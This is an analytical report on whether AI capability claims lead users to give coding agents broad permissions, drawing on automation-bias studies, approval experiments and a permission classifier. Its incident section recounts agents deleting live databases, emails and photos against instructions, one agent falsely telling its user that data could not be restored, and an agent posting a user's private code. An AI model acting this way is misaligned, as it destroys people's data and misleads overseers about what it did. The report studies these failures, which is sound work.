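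The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were fine. Anthropic tested attention separately by planting dangerous commands in the prompts, and most testers approved them. The approval rate seems to have risen, since Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. If Anthropic counted prompts the same way both times, refusals fell from 7% to 3%.

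Users rejected plans 13 times as often as they rejected permission prompts. A plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the work starts, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a change. A prompt concerns a single command and usually interrupts work under way. The difference in rejection rates suggests that users don't approve commands simply because they think the model is always right. Without changing their opinion of the model, they can be demanding about what it should do and hardly look at how it does it.

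This behaviour is less cautious than practitioners say they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 22% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. Yet Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either run it with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The two sources cover different groups of people, though, and a single click on "don't ask again" for a harmless test command counts towards the 62%. The survey respondents were also volunteers, recruited partly through online communities, and may have had unusually strong feelings about permissions.

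Users could also, without contradicting themselves, want to confirm only irreversible actions. In February, Anthropic had Claude classify about a million actions that agents took through its API, the service that lets other companies build on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only before those actions would interrupt its user about once every 125 actions, which is probably much closer to what people in the surveys wanted than a prompt for every command.

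Turning off permission checks removes the prompts for both reversible and irreversible actions. The quarter of sessions that began this way therefore conflict with the stated wish, except where the agent was running on an isolated machine. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions ran on isolated machines. One way to skip the checks is a command-line option that Anthropic named `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The warning in the name evidently doesn't stop people from using a setting they find convenient, although more might use it if the name were milder.

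*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study, gives another reason to doubt that people delegate less when an action is riskier. In the study, 73 students did 16 small jobs on a website, such as editing a post or deleting a user, and 50 of them had an AI assistant that could do the jobs for them. The researchers expected these 50 students to use the assistant less for riskier operations but found no significant difference. On average, the students sent it 0.39 messages per deletion, 0.39 per lookup, 0.35 per new record and 0.25 per update.

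But the students had nothing to lose, because the records belonged to other people and the researchers had told the students to delete them. The number of messages is also a poor measure of how carefully someone worked, since a student might send one message and then check the result closely. The study's other main finding, which is more informative, is that about half of the variation in how much students used the assistant came from consistent differences between people. Dizon and colleagues suspect these differences reflect a general disposition to trust machines, but they didn't measure trust, so habit or a liking for chat interfaces could also explain them.

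Half of the 50 students were also told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Their use rose only modestly, and some hardly used it. A capability claim differs from an instruction because it gives people a reason to delegate. But if study participants largely kept to their own habits when told to delegate, a capability claim on a launch page may not change those habits much either.

### Does experience lead users to grant more?

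Because the rise in auto-approve is gradual, Anthropic attributes it to "a steady accumulation of trust". Users who watch an agent succeed a few hundred times have a reason to trust it more, but the February study didn't measure trust, and three other explanations would also fit a gradual rise.

The first explanation is that users were adjusting the product to suit them. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, so anyone who preferred fewer prompts had to find the setting and change it. Anthropic acknowledges this. Someone could have wanted auto-approve from the first day and taken 30 sessions to discover it.

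Fatigue could also explain why users grant agents more authority. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 32% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Respondents could choose both, so the figures don't show how many people relaxed because they trusted the agent and how many had just stopped reading. One interviewee said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring".

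The third explanation is selection, which can raise the share of auto-approve sessions among experienced users even if nobody changes their setting. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always run full auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If they all use the agent equally often, 20% of their sessions run on auto-approve. If 10 of the first group and 15 of the second like the product enough to reach 750 sessions, then 10 of these 25 experienced users, or 40%, run auto-approve.

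Selection on this scale is plausible because Anthropic's "experienced" users are an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user had to average about five a day. Even ordinary users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions. Anthropic has the data to follow the same users from their first session to their 750th, which would show how much of the increase comes from people changing their minds.

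### Do launches lead users to grant more?

Expert-level claims are most prominent when a company launches a model. If they strongly affected how much authority people grant, usage should jump around each launch. Anthropic wasn't testing this, but it tracked how long Claude Code works before it stops, and the longest turns grew steadily across several model releases.

Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic argues that better models alone would have caused sharp increases at each release. It suggests several causes, including regular users' growing trust in the tool, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. The same argument applies to publicity, since a smooth rise fits growing experience better than it fits a series of launch announcements.

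But this is weak evidence against an effect of capability claims, for several reasons:

- **The trend concerns very few turns.** The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. A claim that persuaded ordinary users to let the agent run for two minutes instead of one would not show up in the longest 0.1% of turns.
- **Turn length isn't authority.** An agent can work for an hour in a sealed-off folder or delete a database in a second. Claims might lead users to choose broader permissions without making any turn longer.
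- **Opposite effects could cancel out.** A launch may make existing users bolder while also attracting cautious beginners, and a new model may finish the same work faster. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled, and Anthropic thinks the newcomers may be part of the reason.
- **Publicity may not come in bursts.** People hear about AI capabilities all year from colleagues, news stories and social media. If their beliefs rise gradually, so will the authority they grant.

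Anthropic's chart also shows a seven-day average, which would spread a sudden jump over a week, though a lasting jump would still be visible. A larger problem is that all the data come from one company's coding tool, whose users mostly write software and can judge a model by running its code. The data include few people who can't check an agent's work, and capability claims may influence those people longest.

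A better test would compare individual users' permission settings in the weeks before and after a launch, and survey a sample of them about what they had read about the new model. It would be evidence of an effect if users who had seen the claims loosened their settings more than others who switched to the same model, although people who read launch posts are probably keener already. The test has become harder to run since February. Auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users in August, and in late October Anthropic announced that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Data from after these changes are weaker evidence of what users would have chosen for themselves.

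### Do users grant too little?

Anthropic's February study argues that users generally grant too little authority, because models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang". If this is right, most users are over-cautious, and an accurate claim about a model's capabilities can help them.

The smooth rise in turn length is one argument for the overhang. If the longest turns kept growing between releases, when the model hadn't changed, the model could presumably have worked for longer all along. Anthropic also reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Its staff know the product unusually well, though, so this pattern may not hold for other users.

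The third argument compares turn length with an outside estimate of the model's ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would have a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, even the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes.

Anthropic warns that these two numbers aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and a model might do five hours of human work in half an hour. METR also tested the model without human involvement or real consequences. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent alone. If failures were equally likely at every moment of a task, a model that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 46 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 4 minutes. These figures are only illustrative, but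 they show how much the right amount of autonomy depends on how often the user can tolerate failure. Five hours might be reasonable for a draft that someone will read anyway, while even four minutes might be too long for changes to a payment system.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in claiming an overhang, because it sells access to its models and people who leave agents running for hours use them more. Its August announcement promoted auto mode partly on productivity, reporting that business customers who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes for review, though those customers chose to adopt it and may already have been more productive. The claim of an overhang is itself a kind of capability claim, made by the vendor, about how far users should trust its product. The commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, and Anthropic published many of the limitations that weaken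 it.

In February, Anthropic said that users give models too little autonomy. In August, it reported that a quarter of sessions began in a mode it considers unsafe in most situations, and that many users had written rules broad enough to defeat the checks. Both can be true, because autonomy in the February study mostly means how long and how independently an agent works, while the August figures are about what it may do without asking permission. Users may be giving agents jobs that are too small and permissions that are too broad. If so, telling them that the model is more capable than they think would help with the first problem but probably make the second worse.

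The disagreement matters for regulation because Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action. It argues that such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that people should instead be able to monitor agents and intervene. Its main evidence that experienced users still supervise is the rise in interruptions. The evidence on fatigue supports its objection to approval rules, since requiring people to click "allow" a hundred times a day doesn't ensure that they read each request.

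The second half, that experienced users watch more closely, is less certain. They interrupt a larger share of turns than new users do, but that share is only about 9%. New users can also stop an action by refusing to approve it, which doesn't count as an interruption, so their lower rate doesn't mean they step in less. If experienced users also have longer turns, they would interrupt a larger share of them even if they were no more watchful from minute to minute.

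The reasons people gave for interrupting are not especially reassuring either. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. Others had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Except perhaps in some of the corrections and "excessive" cases, these users interrupted to get the job done. None of the five most common reasons was that the agent was about to do something dangerous or unauthorised. That may be because such actions are rare, or because users who have stopped reviewing each action don't notice them in time.

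## Do people notice when an agent they trust is wrong?

People often miss an AI's mistakes, even when they have relevant training and time to check. In recent experiments, physicians reached worse diagnoses when a chatbot's advice contained errors, programmers fixed fewer than half of the hidden bugs in an agent's code, and paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. It is much less clear whether people missed these mistakes because they trusted the AI.

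Suppose an agent asks to run a command that would delete the only copy of a customer database, and the user clicks "allow". The user may have assumed that such a capable model wouldn't ask without good reason. They may have approved 60 harmless commands that morning and stopped reading. Or they may have read the command carefully without knowing what it does. The recorded approval would look the same whether the cause was trust, habituation or inability to judge the action. A capability claim directly affects only trust, though it could contribute to the others indirectly, for instance by persuading someone to delegate work they don't understand.

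### Why monitoring fails

The classic research on automation explains missed errors mainly by where people direct their attention. Parasuraman and Riley count both failures of monitoring and biased decisions as misuse of automation. They say monitoring depends on a person's workload, on how reliable and consistent the automation is, and on how noticeable its status indicators are. All three factors make a coding agent's errors easy to miss, because users are often busy with something else, the agent usually succeeds, and a finished job tends to look the same on screen whether the code is right or wrong.

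Automation bias produces errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where they follow its wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats this bias and complacency as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. A pilot who doesn't look at the other instruments can't see that they contradict the autopilot. Experts and novices alike showed complacency and automation bias, and neither simple practice nor instructions got rid of them.

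Parasuraman and Riley's account of false alarms also helps explain careless approvals. Designers often set alarms without considering how rare the danger is, so most warnings are false and people start to ignore them. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and an agent asks before every command, 999 of every 1,000 prompts are false alarms. A plant operator can ignore a bad alarm by doing nothing, but a user who wants the agent to continue has to click "allow". Users who stop paying attention to the prompts therefore over-rely on the agent, even if their opinion of the model never changes.

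Expertise partly protects users from a trusted agent's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were always right for the first 10 mammograms, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

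| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that watched them only on those cases would have had little idea who would catch the system's mistakes. When the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong. All the radiologists saw the same ten correct suggestions at the start, so the experiment can't show how much those contributed to these errors.

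### Physicians and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training in the use of AI protects doctors from automation bias. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians got unmodified recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

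The physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The average understates how far scores fell on the flawed cases, because half of that group's cases had good advice. If both groups did equally well on the cases with good advice, that group scored only about 62% on the three cases with planted errors. Some of its physicians never saw the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

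The result shows that a 20-hour course doesn't make physicians immune. It doesn't show that the course was useless, because there was no untrained group for comparison. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, looked for a remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians.)

Any wrong information might have lowered scores in the trial, whether or not it came from an AI. A colleague's mistaken note would presumably lower them too, and that would not be automation bias. To separate the two effects, the trial would have needed a group who received the same wrong advice attributed to a human physician. An equal drop in that group's scores would have meant that the physicians were responding to bad information in general, and if the drop had been smaller, the difference would be the effect of believing that the advice came from an AI.

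The trial would also need a group with no advice to show whether the planted errors made physicians less accurate than they would have been on their own. If unaided physicians would have scored 62% on the three altered cases, the errors did no harm beyond depriving them of good advice. If they would have scored 80%, the errors lowered their score by 18 points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the baseline, so at least some of the harm is probably real.

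### Giving up a correct answer

A better way to detect deference is to record what people think before they see the AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own.

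The advice raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But in 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. The physician gave up the correct answer in 17 of those, about a third.

Most of these reversals happened when physicians thought at least one of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer. In those cases, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source supported CORA's answer. Relying on the citations was usually sensible, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where a majority of raters found a supporting source and on 66% of the others.

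The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. A physician who was already wavering may have been more likely to see support in a source. Some of the correct first answers were probably guesses, and a physician who guessed is right to give weight to a second opinion.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used a similar before-and-after design with pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38. Time pressure didn't change how often the experts switched wrongly, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

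The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, but this is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so it isn't comparable to the figure of a third. Counted the same way, the 17 reversals in the dermatology study come to 2%. Published rates of automation bias can differ more than tenfold depending on whether researchers count every decision or only those where the AI could have misled someone.

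Both studies also had people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them from deferring to it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. People using an agent nearly always see its proposal first. Few programmers, for example, decide which command they would run before reading the one the agent proposes.

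### One dangerous command

Of these studies, Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers comes closest to an ordinary permission decision. A research vendor hired the testers for what they believed was a coding study, run in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the prompt's text had been changed, so approving it had no effect.

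Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic then ran the same commands through the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937 (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic published the figures of 800 and 6, and the other two cells can be calculated from the totals. Having a tester check each command as well as the classifier would have added little, stopping 943 commands instead of 937. Testers were weakest on the commands that the classifier allowed, where a second check would have been most useful. They refused only 6 of those 116 commands, about 5%.

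The classifier's 89% is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. A classifier that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how many safe commands its classifier blocked in this experiment. The human figure also lacks a false alarm rate, but this matters less because people who refused so few dangerous commands are unlikely to have refused many safe ones.

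About 17% of testers refused a dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, and is the best evidence for it among these studies. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50 before seeing the command, some of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than habituation.

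Even if habituation caused the entire fall, it would account for only 12 percentage points. About 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it. Some of them may already have formed the habit in their normal work. The rest must have approved it for some reason other than a long run of prompts.

The artificial setting is one possible explanation. The testers weren't working on their own code, had no data to lose and were being paid to get through a session. A tester could have noticed the command, correctly reasoned that it could do no real damage in a test environment, and approved it. But people usually take more care when they know someone is watching, so the setting could have biased the result in either direction.

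Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It used the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, and a company that builds a classifier and also chooses the test commands can easily favour the classifier without meaning to. An outside vendor recorded the approvals, which makes the count of 143 more credible but doesn't make the commands representative. Favourable selection is unlikely to explain the whole 75-point gap, but the gap's exact size on real work is much less certain. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

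### When checking doesn't find the bug

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded how people checked an agent's work and at what point the checking failed. An approval alone shows that someone failed to stop an action, but not what they did before approving it.

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it properly. Some had done so deliberately because the work wasn't important. One called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others had realised only afterwards, often because something went visibly wrong. One said that a citation to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". Another said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

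In the main study, 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had an obvious bug that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke one written requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

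Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they hadn't (4.30 against 4.12 in the first half of the session), so the programmers' confidence was almost no help in identifying which code needed another look.

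In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmers did more than run the required checks, but many of their extra checks couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't expose this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

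| How far checking got | Unfixed defects |
|---|---|
| Only the required checks | 6 |
| General checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tests of a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the programmer didn't realise it | 5 |
| The programmer recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Trust probably doesn't explain the last two rows. The programmer had suspected the right part of the code and had the evidence on the screen, but couldn't interpret it or repair the fault. The 23 general checks are more ambiguous. A programmer may rerun an example because they trust the agent and want only quick confirmation, or because they can't think of a better test.

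Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience using AI agents were not measurably better at supervising them. Success rates varied even more by task than by programming skill, from 8% on one defect to 75% on another.

Other results suggest that ability wasn't the only limit. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks became better targeted but no more frequent. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. Participants could also have improved through practice. If suspicion caused the improvement, some of the earlier misses happened because participants hadn't expected the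 agent to be wrong, which is close to what trust means here.

The effect of a visible failure seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious bug, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, one correct task may be enough to undo the caution that a failure creates.

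Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though they presumably spent part of the longer time fixing it. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect (62% compared with 43%). Software that measures supervision by user activity could therefore misclassify careful reading as inattention. Eye-movement and heart-rate measurements weren't reliable enough to use instead.

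These were small tasks with planted bugs, and one participant admitted trying less hard because nothing was at stake. People have more reason to check the code in a real project, but they also have far more of it to read. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, so they could defer more on real projects despite the higher stakes.

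### Trust, habit or inability?

None of these studies varied what participants heard about the AI's competence, so none can show that a capability claim makes people miss more errors. They differ in how well they can identify the other causes of missed errors.

| Study | Trust in the AI | Habituation | Inability to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Possible, but any wrong information might do the same | Unlikely over six cases | Can't tell without an unaided group |
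| Chanda and colleagues | Likely when physicians gave up a right answer | Unlikely over 16 questions | Less likely when the first answer was right |
| Anthropic | Not measured | Probable cause of the fall from 17% to 5% | Not measured |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Possible where checks were general | Little evidence | Likely where programmers misread a test or couldn't fix the bug |

The dermatology study comes closest to isolating trust, because a physician who has just answered a question correctly must have some ability to judge it. But these physicians relied heavily on the sources in front of them. They trusted what looked like evidence for a particular answer, which is different from believing a launch page that calls a model an expert.

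The best evidence that a system's description alone weakens supervision comes from research on automated driving. In the German simulator study, drivers who had read material promoting the automation watched the road less and crashed more. Nobody has repeated the study with an AI agent.

A modified version of Anthropic's experiment could test whether people approve a dangerous command because they can't judge it, because approving has become a habit, or because they trust the agent. Researchers would tell half the testers that the agent performs like a senior engineer and tell the others nothing about its ability. They would also randomise whether the dangerous command appeared as the fifth prompt or the sixtieth. After the session, they would show each tester the command again, with no time limit, and ask what it would do. Testers who couldn't say were unable to judge it. Among those who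 could, more approvals at the sixtieth prompt than at the fifth would suggest habituation, and more approvals in the "senior engineer" group than in the other would suggest trust.

The experiment would need about 1,000 testers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in refusals from 14% to 10% due to the claim. The harm a claim can do at this stage is also limited. Since 86% of people approve a dangerous command without having heard anything special about the agent, a claim could raise approvals by at most 14 percentage points.

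## What has gone wrong when agents held broad permissions?

Agents with broad permissions have deleted live databases, emails and family photos that their users wanted to keep. There is no evidence in the best-documented cases that a capability claim led the user to grant the permission. One user had watched the agent do well for weeks. Two others didn't know how much their agents could access, and one of them had called his agent deceptive the day before he reported the deletion. These cases can't show how often agents exceed their authority. In a benchmark from October 2026, agents did so in 19.2% of runs, but the tasks were modelled on known failures.

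### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

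Lemkin knowingly let the agent work on the app, but he didn't realise that this gave it access to live data. SaaStr had assumed that the test version had its own database, but Replit used a single database for the test and live versions. The freeze was only an instruction in the chat, and SaaStr writes that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The main missing safeguard was a separate test database, which Replit promised within days.

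After the deletion, the agent wrote that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin seems to have believed this, but The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered databases. He did recover the data, but the agent's false answer could have made the loss permanent.

Replit made expert-level claims about its product. Its website compared it to "an entire team of software engineers on demand", according to Dhaka Stream. SaaStr later wrote that "overselling AI capabilities leads to dangerous overreliance and incidents like Lemkin's", but it doesn't say that Lemkin believed Replit's claims or gave the agent more access because of them. His posts at the time suggest other motives. On July 17, he wrote that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day", and by July 18 he was reporting the deletion. TechTarget's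 *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* notes that he had also called the process "addictive". Replit's claims may have attracted him initially, but by the ninth day he was relying on an agent he didn't trust.

### Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had used the AI agent OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks before connecting it to her real one. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

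Yue explained that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier conversation to make room for more, and that the condensed version left out her instruction (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her screenshot shows four messages sent between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., from "What's going on?" to "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

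Yue had knowingly given the agent the ability to delete email, which it would have needed to carry out any suggestion she accepted. She had not authorised it to delete anything on its own initiative, but the only safeguard against that was a sentence in the conversation. The software did not enforce a confirmation rule, and she had no stop command that worked remotely.

No account of the case mentions a capability claim. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* says the agent had gained Yue's trust over weeks on a test inbox. Good past experience of this kind usually justifies wider permissions. After the Replit deletion, SaaStr recommended starting agents on minimal permissions and granting more as they proved reliable, which is roughly what Yue did. Her test couldn't reveal the problem because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

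### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On April 24, its founder had the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, working in a staging environment (a copy of the system meant for testing). According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent hit a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

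Crane's and Railway's accounts agree that the agent used a stored token with far more power than its purpose required, but differ on whether Crane could have made a safer one. Crane says he had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the token had account-wide access and that narrower kinds existed. He admits that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

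A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab says the narrower tokens limit which workspace, project or environment a program can reach, but he doesn't say they limit what it can do there. If the web domains belonged to the live system, a program with a token confined to that system might still have been able to delete its data.

Crane had authorised the agent to work on a test copy and did not knowingly let it delete live data. But an agent that can read the files on a machine can also use any passwords stored in them. Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, but deleted them immediately when a program sent the request directly. It has since added the delay for direct requests too.

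Crane expected vendors to reply that he should have used a better model, and wrote that he was already running "the most capable model in the industry" on its most expensive tier. This is the closest any of the cases comes to a capability claim. It shows that Crane thought highly of the model, but his opinion can't explain why he gave it the power to delete live data, since he didn't know he had done so. It might explain why he let the agent work without watching each step, although he doesn't say so. He was also writing after the event, when he was angry with his vendors and in contact with a lawyer.

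Most of his complaint is about safety claims. Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" in its documentation that could stop commands from destroying a live system, and TechTarget reports that Replit billed itself as "the safest place for vibe coding". Even users who think the model is mediocre might give an agent more authority after reading a claim like this, because they expect something else to catch its mistakes. The experiments on how people respond to descriptions of AI mostly varied how capable or humanlike the system sounded, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a safety claim.

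When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, though Crane and many headline writers called it a confession. The model wrote it afterwards, in reply to an accusing question, and Replit's agent had been wrong about whether its user could recover the data.

### Claude Opus 5, July 2026

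The developer in this case deliberately gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a website's live database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, summarises the developer's Reddit post about the event, which the AI Incident Database dates to July 28.

The agent used a tool called Prisma to find what had changed in the database's structure. For that comparison, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it wipes and rebuilds. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, so Prisma reset all 22 tables, including the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. A few minutes later, the agent stopped, reported that it had destroyed the database and said it was at fault. The site was a personal project, and the developer recovered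 or rebuilt most of the content from partial backups and other sources.

The developer had no separate test database and hadn't restricted the agent to read-only access, and the agent could run commands without asking. An approval prompt might not have helped much, since testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most commands that were clearly dangerous, and this command, `prisma migrate diff`, sounds like a harmless comparison. To refuse it, the developer would have had to notice that the address after `--shadow-database-url` belonged to the live site and know that Prisma would wipe the database there.

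Another user, Nick Davydov, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to tidy up his wife's desktop. Cowork asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. According to dev.ua, it then deleted a folder of family photos that it had been trying to rename. The prompt didn't protect him because the damage came from a different action than the sensible one he had approved. He recovered the photos with Apple's help.

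### Did anyone grant access because of a claim?

The accounts of the Yue and Opus 5 cases don't mention capability claims, but this is only weak evidence that the claims had no effect. People rarely write that they gave an agent access because of a launch post, either because it would be embarrassing or because they don't remember what first impressed them, and reporters don't usually ask.

Some users admit to over-reliance. In March 2026, Claude Code deleted a website operator's live set-up, including a database with two and a half years of records. The operator, Grigorev, wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" to run commands that manage cloud servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. He now reviews every plan and runs destructive actions himself. Over-reliance could come from a company's claims,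 earlier successes or haste, and the quoted admission doesn't show which led to his.

Agents can also get broad authority from default settings. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding agent Antigravity reports that it wiped a hard drive while trying to clean up one project folder. The user blames automatic execution, which they say was on by default.

AI companies have had similar problems with their own agents. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic had delegated the work, and it presumably knew more about the model's abilities and limits than any customer could learn from a launch page.

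### How often do agents overreach?

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned incidents like these into a benchmark. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its user's instruction, then varied the setting, the stakes and the circumstances to produce 286 tasks. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as completion and which actions count as overreach. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. One agent posted some of the user's private code there from the user's account and then reported the correct fix, so it was scored as completing the task but exceeding its authorisation.

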